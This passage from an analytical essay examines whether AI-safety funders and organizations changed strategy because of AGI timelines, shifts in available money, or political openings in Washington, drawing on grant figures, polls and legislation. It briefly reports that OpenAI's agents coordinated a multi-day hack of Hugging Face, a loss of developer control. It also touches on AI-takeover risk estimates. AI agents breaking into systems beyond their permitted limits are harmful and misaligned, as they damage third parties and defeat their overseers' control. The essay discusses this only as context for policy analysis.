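| Technical research will pay off more as models improve | Berger, 2025 | Coefficient Giving says it has, and tripled its funding | Undecided |
| Nobody is likely to solve alignment in time | MIRI, 2024 | Nobody has, but AGI has not clearly arrived | Undecided |
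| Policy work has become more tractable | Berger, early 2024 | Less political interest and more organized opposition by the end of that year | Contradicted for 2024 |
| AI companies won't restrain themselves | FLI, 2024–2026 | They didn't pause in 2023; OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack | Undecided |

The first belief in the table has the best support and did the most to change Berger's mind. This is the strongest evidence that at least one organization changed strategy because it learned something. The evidence on technical research is much weaker. More grants show that the funder still believed in the research, but they don't show that it makes advanced AI safer.

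The Hugging Face attack is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack over several days, which shows that companies can temporarily lose control of their systems and makes a larger loss of control easier to imagine. But people noticed the attack and survived it, so someone who thinks developers will learn from such accidents could find it mildly reassuring.

### If AGI comes late

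Defenders of 80,000 Hours will have a reasonable answer to critics of its focus on AGI even if AGI has not arrived by 2040. The 2025 announcement described the strategy as a bet that was right "ex ante and in expectation", meaning on the information available at the time. In the model, an organization with *p* = 20% and *S* = 5 should choose short-horizon work even though there is an 80% chance that AGI will come late.

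This answer is correct, but it makes the decision depend heavily on *S*. If AGI will probably come late, hurrying makes sense only if a person or a dollar does much more good in the early case. People who write about timelines call this greater "leverage".

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists several reasons to expect safety work to have more leverage if AGI comes soon. Fewer people will have had a chance to work on safety, so each of them matters more. It is also easier to plan for AI that resembles today's than for a system based on methods nobody has invented. And people who prepare for early AGI can usually change plans if it comes later, while people who prepare for late AGI may have no time to adjust if it comes early. Delaney also gives reasons to focus on later dates, such as that many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years. He finds the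 case for acting on shorter timelines a bit stronger, and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived.

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, are less convinced. Their note for Forethought compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept that the risk of AI taking over is probably higher, and gets less attention, if this happens early. But the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large by 2035 and give its members longer to work out what to do.

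They also argue that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future would otherwise go well. A world that avoids a takeover could still let a few people seize power, suffer a terrible war or pandemic, or settle permanently on bad values. Each author guessed the chance of avoiding each of these failures and multiplied the chances together, leaving out the risk of takeover itself.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
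|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's figure for 2035 is 29% higher than for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54% higher. Both rated 2027 lower than 2035 mainly because they think extreme concentrations of power are more likely if AGI comes very soon. They marked down 2045 because China and other authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. If 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Taylor and MacAskill stress that these are rough guesses and that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

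They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully before the end of 2027. If they're right, urgency makes more sense for some of the people 80,000 Hours advises than for Coefficient Giving. But Coefficient Giving has another reason to hurry, which applies even if AGI arrives in 2035. It considers money received today more valuable than money received in two years, because new organizations need time to hire and expand.

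In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival, but worries that people already working on AI risk may have gone too far and started betting on it instead of hedging against it. He sees only about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that needs five years to have any effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord once decided there wasn't time to write another book, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

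He grants that AI safety work is especially valuable now because so few people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Still, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. By that standard, an organization can be right to expect early AGI and still cut too much long-term work.

An organization also can't defend every failed forecast by saying that it was right in expectation. If it gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each of five successive two-year periods, its forecasts imply a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) that ten years will pass without AGI, so it has little to explain if that happens. If it had said 50% each time, the chance would have been only 3%, and nobody should trust its next forecast. 80,000 Hours gave no number, so its forecast is hard to test this way.

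The value of short-horizon work is easier to test because the work should produce results within a few years, whether or not AGI has arrived. If lawmakers keep rejecting the bills and AI companies ignore the research, *S* was probably lower than the organization thought, even if AGI arrives in 2029.

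## Changes in available money as an explanation

A funder can spend more on AI simply because it has more money, and may stop making grants it still believes in when it has less. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half in 2022. In 2026, under its new name, it was preparing for a share of tens of billions of dollars a year from people who had become rich from AI. Changes this large could have affected its grants even if its staff's beliefs had stayed the same.

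### The losses of 2022

At the start of 2022, Open Philanthropy planned to give about $800 million that year, twice as much as in 2021, and about $1.2 billion in 2025. Then the stock market fell, and so did the shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company, in which Moskovitz still had a large holding. Open Philanthropy changed its plans midway through the year and recommended over $650 million.

The other loss was of money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who had set out at 20 to make as much money as he could and give it all away. Early in 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle give up to $1 billion. Its first open call drew about 1,700 applications. By September the whole FTX Foundation had given away about $160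 million. Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants that year probably came to around $200 million, if they followed its usual split, so the FTX Foundation was already giving on a similar scale.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grant commitments. Open Philanthropy had never taken money from FTX, but it now had many more applicants and a smaller fortune to draw on. It invited applications from groups that had lost money and, according to *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, expected some indirect cases, such as people who had been counting on a share of someone else's FTX grant. It also paused most new commitments on AI, pandemics and effective altruism community growth.

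The pause lasted until about the end of December. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained how his staff had set a new funding bar. They ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-associated funders, by asking which of any two they would keep if they could make only one. They then compared the cost of funding everything above various points in the ranking with what Open Philanthropy could afford each year. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a funder that spends 8% of its initial capital each year runs out in about 20 years, and one that spends 5.5% in about 50.

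About 40% of Open Philanthropy's grants from those 18 months, by value, would have cleared the new bar outright. Another 30% would have cleared it under certain conditions, such as being quick to investigate. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have passed, and he stressed that this didn't make the other 45% bad grants.

In theory, he wrote, a funder should estimate how much good each grant does per dollar and compare that with the worst grant it would make. He had seen several attempts at this but didn't trust any enough to act on them, so he worked from the budget instead. If Open Philanthropy turned down a project in early 2023 that it would have funded a year earlier, the reason may therefore have been the fall in Meta stock and the failure of a cryptocurrency exchange, rather than a change in anyone's views about AI.

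The bar for funding had also been lower while FTX was giving. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, when FTX's commitments made money look plentiful. The purchase would not have met the bar after FTX collapsed, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell the property. Berger didn't find the change in the bar very embarrassing in itself. He argued that if none of a funder's grants look worse after expected funding halves, the funder wasn't spending aggressively enough before.

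### Cutting global health first

Open Philanthropy's largest cut was to global health. It had given $350 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2022, and in October 2023 it committed $300 million for the next three years, or $100 million a year. GiveWell (2023) wrote that it would need strong growth in other donations to make up the difference, but these rose only from $253 million in 2022 to $255 million in 2023, according to *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023*. GiveWell had also expected $250 million from Open Philanthropy for 2023 but allocated only $100 million of the new commitment to that year.

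Berger and Oehlsen (2023) wrote in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years* that all of the changes came from Open Philanthropy. GiveWell's programs hadn't become less effective. Since July 2022, Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar for global health by about three-quarters, so it would now pay only about $50 for an extra year of healthy life, down from about $87.

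GiveWell bore so much of the cut because many of its grants were close to the bar. Other donors already paid for its best opportunities, so Open Philanthropy's money went to the next best. These were often programs, such as distributing malaria drugs, that can absorb much more money before becoming much less cost-effective. In research and advocacy, the first few grants in a field may do a lot of good and later ones much less, so a small rise in the bar excludes fewer grants. Open Philanthropy had also promised its other global health programs about 75% of what it expected to spend on them in 2024, which left it less to cut there.

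| Date | Available assets (end of 2021 = 100) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | About 50 | Pause most new longtermist commitments, then raise the bar |
| October 2023 | About 67 | Cut GiveWell's funding to $100 million a year |
| March 2024 | About 75 | Aim to double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years |

### The case that money moved first

These losses could have shifted Open Philanthropy's giving toward AI even if nobody there had changed their mind about AI. The fall in assets mostly reduced its giving to GiveWell. Meanwhile, FTX's collapse left good AI safety projects without a funder, so each additional dollar Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety could do more good than before. Both effects would have raised AI's share of the total. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, because Open Philanthropy began reconsidering how to divide its money in late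 2022, just after the losses.

The later growth also looks less remarkable next to Open Philanthropy's early 2022 plan to triple its giving, which would have meant giving about $1.2 billion in 2025. It actually gave over $1 billion that year. This record total may have done little more than bring its giving up to the level it had planned before the market fell and ChatGPT came out.

But the plan of early 2022 covered all causes, so it doesn't explain why AI later took a larger share of the money. Berger and Oehlsen also gave "events in the world" as one reason for reconsidering the split. A shortage of grantmakers limited AI grants too. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (March 2026), Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. Losing some of its budget may make little difference to a program that is short of staff, and a larger budget may not help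 until it has hired more people.

### New money from AI

Good Ventures' assets recovered before the AI fortunes arrived. Forbes India reports that by November 2025, Moskovitz had about $11 billion of his own and the foundation had about $10 billion, not counting donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which donors recommend grants). He and Tuna gave away over $600 million in fiscal 2025, about 3% of that $21 billion, but their fortune kept growing.

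Under Karnofsky's 2023 assumptions, spending $21 billion over 50 years would mean giving about $1.2 billion a year, and spending it over 20 years about $1.7 billion a year. Tuna was 40 at the time and Moskovitz 41. They could have doubled or almost tripled their giving just to keep their old promise to give away nearly everything in their lifetimes.

Their stake in Anthropic, estimated at $500 million, was a small part of this wealth and less than the couple gave away that year. If the nonprofit vehicle that held the shares has kept them, they are presumably worth far more now. Still, the stake could hardly explain the growth in AI grants during 2025.

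Coefficient Giving was also raising more from other people. Berger had written in March 2025 that Good Ventures was close to spending at the rate its founders would need to give everything away as planned, so further growth would depend more on new donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that more donors were "joining all the time". Much of their money was for causes other than AI. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Lucy Southworth, the wife of Google co-founder Larry Page, were among those who helped start two funds of over $100 million each, one to reduce lead poisoning and one to promote economic growth. Donors like these can lower AI's share of Coefficient Giving's total without affecting its AI program. But Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of AI safety funders, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions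 that some of them have billions to give.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, became a very large funder. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for work on health and on "AI resilience", which means helping society withstand the risks of AI. Berger said in September 2026 that Coefficient Giving had also funded a lot of work on AI resilience, and that the foundation had hired one of his colleagues to lead its work on disease.

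Berger was speaking to Semafor's editor-in-chief (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) before either Anthropic or OpenAI had gone public. Nan Ransohoff, whose estimate EA Funds cites, had calculated that the two listings would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spend 10% of that each year, they will give $37 billion annually, which Berger put at around $40 billion. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, though less than 10% of all American philanthropy. Coefficient Giving spent about a tenth as much as the Gates Foundation in 2025. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much of the new money would come to it, because each donor would decide individually.

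Even a small part of $40 billion would greatly increase funding for AI safety. Five percent would be $2 billion a year, twice what Good Ventures expected to give for AI in 2026.

Anthropic listed that autumn at a record $1.5 trillion. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth another $75 billion at the same price. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) had predicted in October that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create the world's largest charitable organizations.

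Most of this money has only been promised so far. In the Spear's article *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, the consultant Ben Morton Wright praises the founders' pledge but says he isn't seeing hard evidence of billions going to big problems. The historian Benjamin Soskis told WFTV that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away, though he thinks people who got rich on AI may feel more urgency. It's also unclear how much the new donors care about AI safety. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have taken a pledge, popular in effective altruism, to give away 10% of their wealth, but the company has 5,300 employees. One co-founder is reportedly about to donate to a savings program for American children.

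### Why shares are better evidence than totals

Coefficient Giving expected to roughly triple its AI commitments in 2026, but it was also giving far more to GiveWell's recommendations. On 30 November it added $3.5 billion to the $1 billion it had already committed for the year. Otis Reid, who runs its global health work, explained in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) that GiveWell's ordinary grants would get $1.5 billion in 2027 and an expanded malaria program would get $2 billion over 2027 and 2028. GiveWell had been getting $100 million a year until 2025. Grants can grow this much without malaria having become ten times as important, so a threefold rise in AI grants is not enough to show that AI had become three times as important.

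Suppose a funder divides its money between AI and everything else, and each has logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of the money adds the same amount of good. The value of the next dollar is *a*/*x* for AI and *b*/*y* for the rest, where *x* and *y* are the amounts already spent and *a* and *b* measure how promising the funder thinks each is. The best division makes these values equal, so *x*/*y* = *a*/*b* whatever the size of the budget. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, AI gets a fifth of the money, which is $100 million from a budget of $500 million and $200 million from a budget of $1 billion.

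Suppose the budget stays at $500 million but the funder decides that AI is twice as promising, so *a* rises to 2. AI's share becomes a third, or about $167 million. Someone who saw only that AI grants had risen from $100 million to $167 million couldn't tell whether the funder had changed its mind about AI or its budget had grown to $833 million. They could tell from AI's share of the budget, which would be 33% if the funder had changed its mind and 20% if only the budget had grown.

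Coefficient Giving's own AI figures, which cover technical safety, security and field-building, allow a rough version of this test.

| Year | AI commitments | All giving | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | About $670 million | 25% |
| 2025 | $351 million | About $1 billion | 35% |
| 2026 (expected) | About $1 billion | $2.0–2.6 billion | 38–50% |

The range for 2026 depends on how one counts the money for GiveWell. Coefficient Giving had promised $1 billion for the year but had funded only about $373 million in grants by the end of November. The rest of the total is $1 billion for AI, $150 million for biosecurity and about $480 million for everything else, roughly the 2025 level. The total is $2.6 billion if one counts the whole promise and $2.0 billion if one counts only the grants made. Smith reported in September that Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion.

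If AI's share of the budget had stayed at 25% in 2025, AI would have received about $250 million. The larger budget accounts for a little over $80 million of the $183 million increase, which is less than half, and AI's larger share accounts for the other $100 million. By the same calculation, the larger budget accounts for between just over half and almost nine-tenths of the increase in 2026.

This assumes that returns diminish in the same way everywhere, and Berger and Oehlsen's explanation of the 2023 cut suggests they don't. Suppose GiveWell can use any amount of money about equally well, while AI's returns still diminish. Then the funder in the example gives AI $100 million and GiveWell the rest. AI's share is 20% if the budget is $500 million, 33% if it falls to $300 million and 10% if it doubles to $1 billion. The share changes a lot although the funder's beliefs haven't changed. This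 is a reason not to treat any rise in AI's share after the losses of 2022 as strong evidence of a change in beliefs.

This assumption makes the recent rise in AI's share more significant, though, because a richer funder with the same beliefs would have given all the extra money to GiveWell, and AI's share would have fallen. At Coefficient Giving, the share rose in 2025 and at least held steady in 2026. The assumption is probably only partly true, since Reid acknowledges that more money does lower the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's next grant. Something besides money must have changed, but it may have been the supply of good AI projects rather than anyone's timelines.

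AI's share could easily fall in 2027. If half the malaria money goes out that year, GiveWell's recommendations will get $2.5 billion, and AI grants will have to grow two and a half times to keep the same share. A drop wouldn't mean that Coefficient Giving had become less worried about AI.

Funders can also give more by deciding to spend sooner, without having more money. Reid attributes the latest increase mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's longstanding wish to give faster. At $2.5 billion a year for GiveWell and $1 billion for AI, they would use up $21 billion in about seven years, so either their fortune has grown a great deal since late 2025 or they no longer plan to spread it over their lifetimes. Short timelines could be a reason to hurry, a possibility Berger raised in March 2025, but the reasons Reid gives would apply even without short timelines. For example, he expects that many more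 donors will soon support the same programs, and that saving a life will cost more once they have funded the cheapest opportunities.

Suppose saving a life costs $5,000 today, about what GiveWell estimates for its top charities, and will cost $7,500 once the new donors arrive. A donor with $1 million can save 200 lives now or 133 later. The expected wealth of Anthropic's employees can therefore affect how fast Good Ventures spends before those employees have given anything.

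### Exposure to a fall in AI valuations

Stan's worry that scrutiny of AI companies will depend on their valuations didn't really apply to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, and the Anthropic stake was only about 2% of the $21 billion that Forbes India counted. The worry will apply more if the new donors give as much as people expect, because most of their wealth is in one company's shares.

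The value of the Anthropic co-founders' pledges already changes with the market. Earlier in 2026, when Forbes put each co-founder's wealth at about $15.5 billion, Spear's calculated that their promise to give away 80% was worth $86.8 billion. At the listing price it was worth $112 billion. Nobody had decided to give more, and a fall in the share price could erase the roughly $25 billion increase. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the value of those shares could change before then.

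FTX is an imperfect precedent. Bankman-Fried's fortune vanished within days amid fraud, whereas shares in a large listed company seldom become worthless, and donors who have sold their shares no longer depend on the price. The danger for charities is in the period after donors promise money but before they sell their shares. A charity that hires staff in early 2027 because it has heard about $40 billion a year would be taking some of the same risk as the Future Fund's grantees in 2022.

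Coefficient Giving has responded to a related worry, that it might be lenient with companies it partly owns. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), it will by default donate any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the foundation, which buys mosquito nets. This removes a conflict of interest but doesn't change its donors' own financial exposure to AI companies. It also makes a little of the charity's future income depend on AI valuations, which may be why the charity told supporters that the gift wouldn't produce cash for some time and that it still needed their donations.

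A better defense is that AI safety may be the one cause that ought to depend on AI valuations, because its funding would grow when AI progress speeds up and the field needs more money, and shrink when progress stalls and there is less to worry about. But share prices can fall while AI keeps improving. AI safety lost one of its largest funders in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. High borrowing costs could lower AI share prices without making the models any less dangerous. Strict safety laws might also lower them, which would reduce funding for the people who campaigned for those laws.

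Donors can reduce the risk by selling shares. Moskovitz has gradually been selling his Meta stock, so by March 2024 Open Philanthropy could report that it was less exposed to the price of one stock than in 2022. Many Anthropic employees will get their first real chance to sell in the spring.

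## Political openings as an explanation

An organization can worry about AI for years and still put off lobbying until lawmakers are ready to listen. Perhaps ChatGPT and the events that followed made policy work more worthwhile, while the organizations' view of the danger stayed much the same. In the threshold model, this would be a rise in *S* without a rise in *p*.

Open Philanthropy's record offers some support for this. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* made the case for AI policy about two years before ChatGPT. It cited the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, as an example of how much the governance of a technology can reduce catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's staff already thought such work could matter for AI, but few members of Congress were interested at the time.

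### Two openings and a closing

Washington became receptive to AI safety in 2023, turned against it in 2025 and became receptive again in 2026.

| Date | Event | Effect on policy work |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Public attention grows |
| May 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies in the Senate | Congress opens |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs an executive order on AI | White House opens |
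| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies discuss AI safety at Bletchley Park in England | Other governments open |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Setback in the states |
| 20 January 2025 | Donald Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order | White House closes |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI laws | States stay open |
| September 2025 | California passes a law on how the largest AI companies manage catastrophic risks | States open further |
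| December 2025 | New York passes its RAISE Act; Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Mixed |
| April–May 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos; the White House considers reviewing new models | White House opens a little |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Congress begins to open |
| 23–24 September 2026 | Members of Congress introduce bills to ban superintelligence | Congress opens further |
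| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six technology executives sign a voluntary accord | Mixed |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Congress opens widely, but Trump keeps his veto |

Several organizations acted during the first opening. FLI published its pause letter four months after ChatGPT's release. MIRI turned to policy in 2023, and Open Philanthropy issued its first open call for policy proposals in 2024. All three had worried about AI for years, so the timing fits a change in political conditions at least as well as a change in their beliefs.

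Events also prompted the second opening. Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* quotes a press report that Trump's hands-off policy began to change after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws in software. But the change was limited, since Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

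By mid-September, Senators John Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley were each promoting an AI bill. Kennedy wanted a "kill switch" and Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on any of the bills. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the ban a week later. Their bills would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under the House version, companies would have to stop training models above 10^25 operations until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The Standard reports that people who recklessly broke some provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

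The September accord relies mainly on voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

The midterm elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every Democrat supported an AI bill, four Republican senators would be enough to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House would have to join the Democrats. The libertarian Cato Institute welcomes this obstacle in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, because it expects the veto to stop heavy-handed rules while leaving room for narrow ones.

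*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counts 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Amram had an AI model grade the statements, then checked nearly all the senators' grades himself but checked the House less thoroughly. Support for strong safety laws is probably well short of these totals, since a legislator who takes the risk seriously may still vote against a particular bill.

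### How far public opinion moved

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025 (Pew, *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence*, 2026) and 52% in June 2026 (Pew, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 could easily be sampling noise. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase since 2021 came in the first two years.

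Public concern rose early and changed little while Washington turned against regulation and then back toward it. Public attention to AI explains those changes in Washington better, because politicians can ignore a worry that voters rarely think about. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in June 2025.

Other polls ask about speed and regulation.

| Survey date | Question | Result |
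|---|---|---|
| 16–18 September 2026 (CBS/YouGov) | What should happen to AI development? | Most want to slow it; very few want to stop it completely |
| 24–28 September 2026 (AP-NORC) | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| October 2026 (Navigator) | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
| October 2026 (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | How high is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% high |

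Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that support for more regulation had grown by six points since December 2025. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) finds that majorities of both parties hold that view, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing. Neither party has an obvious advantage to protect, since 39% of adults trust neither to handle AI well. The poll questions are paraphrased here.

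The public's worries only partly match those of AI safety organizations. In the poll that found 33% seeing a high risk of extinction, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) explains that most people want to slow AI down but not stop it, because they expect medical breakthroughs and think the United States must develop AI faster than China.

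The election results have the same ambiguity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combines two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. The 56% could therefore include people who were angry about electricity bills but had no opinion about superintelligence.

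### What the organizations said about timing

Some organizations explicitly connected their work to these openings. In early 2024, Berger based his hopes for policy on the previous year's laws, summits and safety institutes. Bourgon's account of MIRI's new plan mentioned the 2023 Senate forum.

Ten days after the midterms, Wiblin of 80,000 Hours called the next two years a "crucial window" for AI in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thought the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left with a public warning, had done the most to build support in Congress. Later that month, his colleague Rodriguez told listeners that powerful people were listening "more than ever before".

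Nat Purser, who works on US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP in December that she was more optimistic about federal rules than she had been a year earlier because the public was more engaged and several states had passed laws. She saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

In September 2026, with the second opening well under way, Coefficient Giving gave two reasons for expanding its AI grants so fast: shorter timelines and the expected wave of new donors. It didn't mention politics. Its policy staff might have given another reason, but a political opening can't explain most of that money, because the grants Coefficient Giving described were mainly for technical work, security and field-building, which depend less on Congress.

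Political openings explain what 80,000 Hours talked about from week to week better than they explain its decision to concentrate on AGI. On 10 November, shortly after a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China, it published a piece on China's dependence on American chips. Three days later it published its plan for the new Congress. But it had decided to concentrate on AGI in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, when federal policy looked much less promising.

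### What happened when Washington closed

If political openings alone drove policy work, organizations should have done less of it in 2025. The new administration had revoked Biden's AI order, and industry supporters were also trying to stop states from regulating AI. AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* describes repeated federal attempts to do so that year, including a threat to add limits on state AI laws to the annual defense bill.

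Most of the available evidence suggests the opposite. FLI doubled spending on its own programs in 2025 and tripled its marketing. SFF's Freedom Track gave far more than SFF had planned, much of it to policy groups. GovAI, an AI governance research body, calls 2025 its most productive year for research in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and announces plans for a larger presence in Washington.

Open Philanthropy is harder to judge because it published no total for policy grants in 2025. It gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, about $11.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. It had already funded the institute in 2024. Coefficient Giving also invited proposals on AI governance until January 2026, but it excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks, even though the administration had little interest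 in those risks.

Open Philanthropy's published figures don't show whether it cut policy grants to help pay for that year's growth in technical grants. If it did, that would support the political explanation.

A defender of the political explanation can reply that the opening moved to the states. California and New York passed safety laws in 2025, and the Illinois legislature passed one in 2026 that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the country's strongest. Campaigners also turned to the states. In February 2026 FLI began advertising in five of them, and Claire Zabel's advice to people changing jobs included pushing for state laws at groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project.

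The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also looked for allies who might influence a Republican administration, such as the Trump supporters at its New Orleans meeting in January 2026. FLI told its newsletter readers that month that Trump voters wanted AI regulation. These choices make sense for an organization that has lost its access to the White House and hopes to regain it.

A hostile government can also make policy work more valuable. If Congress had banned state AI laws for ten years, the campaigns in California and New York would have been largely wasted, so helping to defeat the ban could do a great deal of good without getting any new rules passed. This complicates the simple version of the explanation, because *S* can rise both when lawmakers become friendlier and when they threaten to do lasting damage.

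Organizations also have reason to prepare when policymakers aren't interested. Suppose there is a 25% chance each year of an opening that lasts only weeks, and a team needs a year to draft a good bill and get to know the people who could pass it. A team hired after the opening arrives would be too late. Keeping a team costs $2 million a year and the average wait is four years, so being ready costs about $8 million per opening. A funder who thinks having a bill ready for an opening is worth $20 million should keep paying for the team in the years without one.

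Wiblin gives similar advice. He expects another shocking incident to make politicians 10 or even 100 times more willing to act, and wants people to draft laws now while they have time to think. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) compares this kind of legislation to the emergency laws that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and during the pandemic. It also raises a concern that draft rules for independent evaluators in some of the smaller bills might exclude nonprofits such as METR, which already test advanced models.

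This reasoning preserves the political explanation but makes it hard to test. If spending in open years counts as using an opening and spending in closed years counts as preparing for one, almost any budget fits. The evidence from 2025 suggests that the organizations cared about policy for reasons that outlasted one friendly administration. Politics explains fairly well why they turned to states, voters and conservatives, but not why they kept working on policy.

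Coefficient Giving's later hiring fits either reading. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced in July that Watney would oversee the organization's US AI policy and government relations. By then the White House had begun to take AI risks more seriously, but the search for someone this senior may well have started before that.

### Openings the organizations helped to make

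The explanation also depends on openings coming from outside the field, but AI safety organizations helped create some of them. FLI's pause letter came about two months before the 2023 Senate hearings and probably helped make AI risk a topic there. Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows in congressional offices at the time. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* claimed that a "small army" of effective altruists was dominating Washington's approach to AI.

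That may exaggerate their influence, but Berger thought policymakers would have been slower to act without Open Philanthropy's efforts. If he was right, the organization's earlier beliefs caused some of the receptiveness that supposedly explains its later grants.

The superintelligence ban is a more recent case. A photograph in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows Sanders speaking at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September 2026. He introduced his bill eight days later. Stanciuc had reported on the morning of the Assembly that Sanders wanted a ban, so FLI can't have given him the idea that day. But FLI had been calling for a ban for almost a year, and the Assembly gave him a sympathetic audience. Sanders was also trying to widen the political opening himself. When the bill came out, he urged election candidates to "start talking about it now", according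 to Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026).

Other campaigners tried to change who sits in Congress. Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes two super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) that a pair of former representatives set up to support candidates who favor stronger AI rules. Their candidates may have benefited from the Democratic landslide, but Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among its causes.

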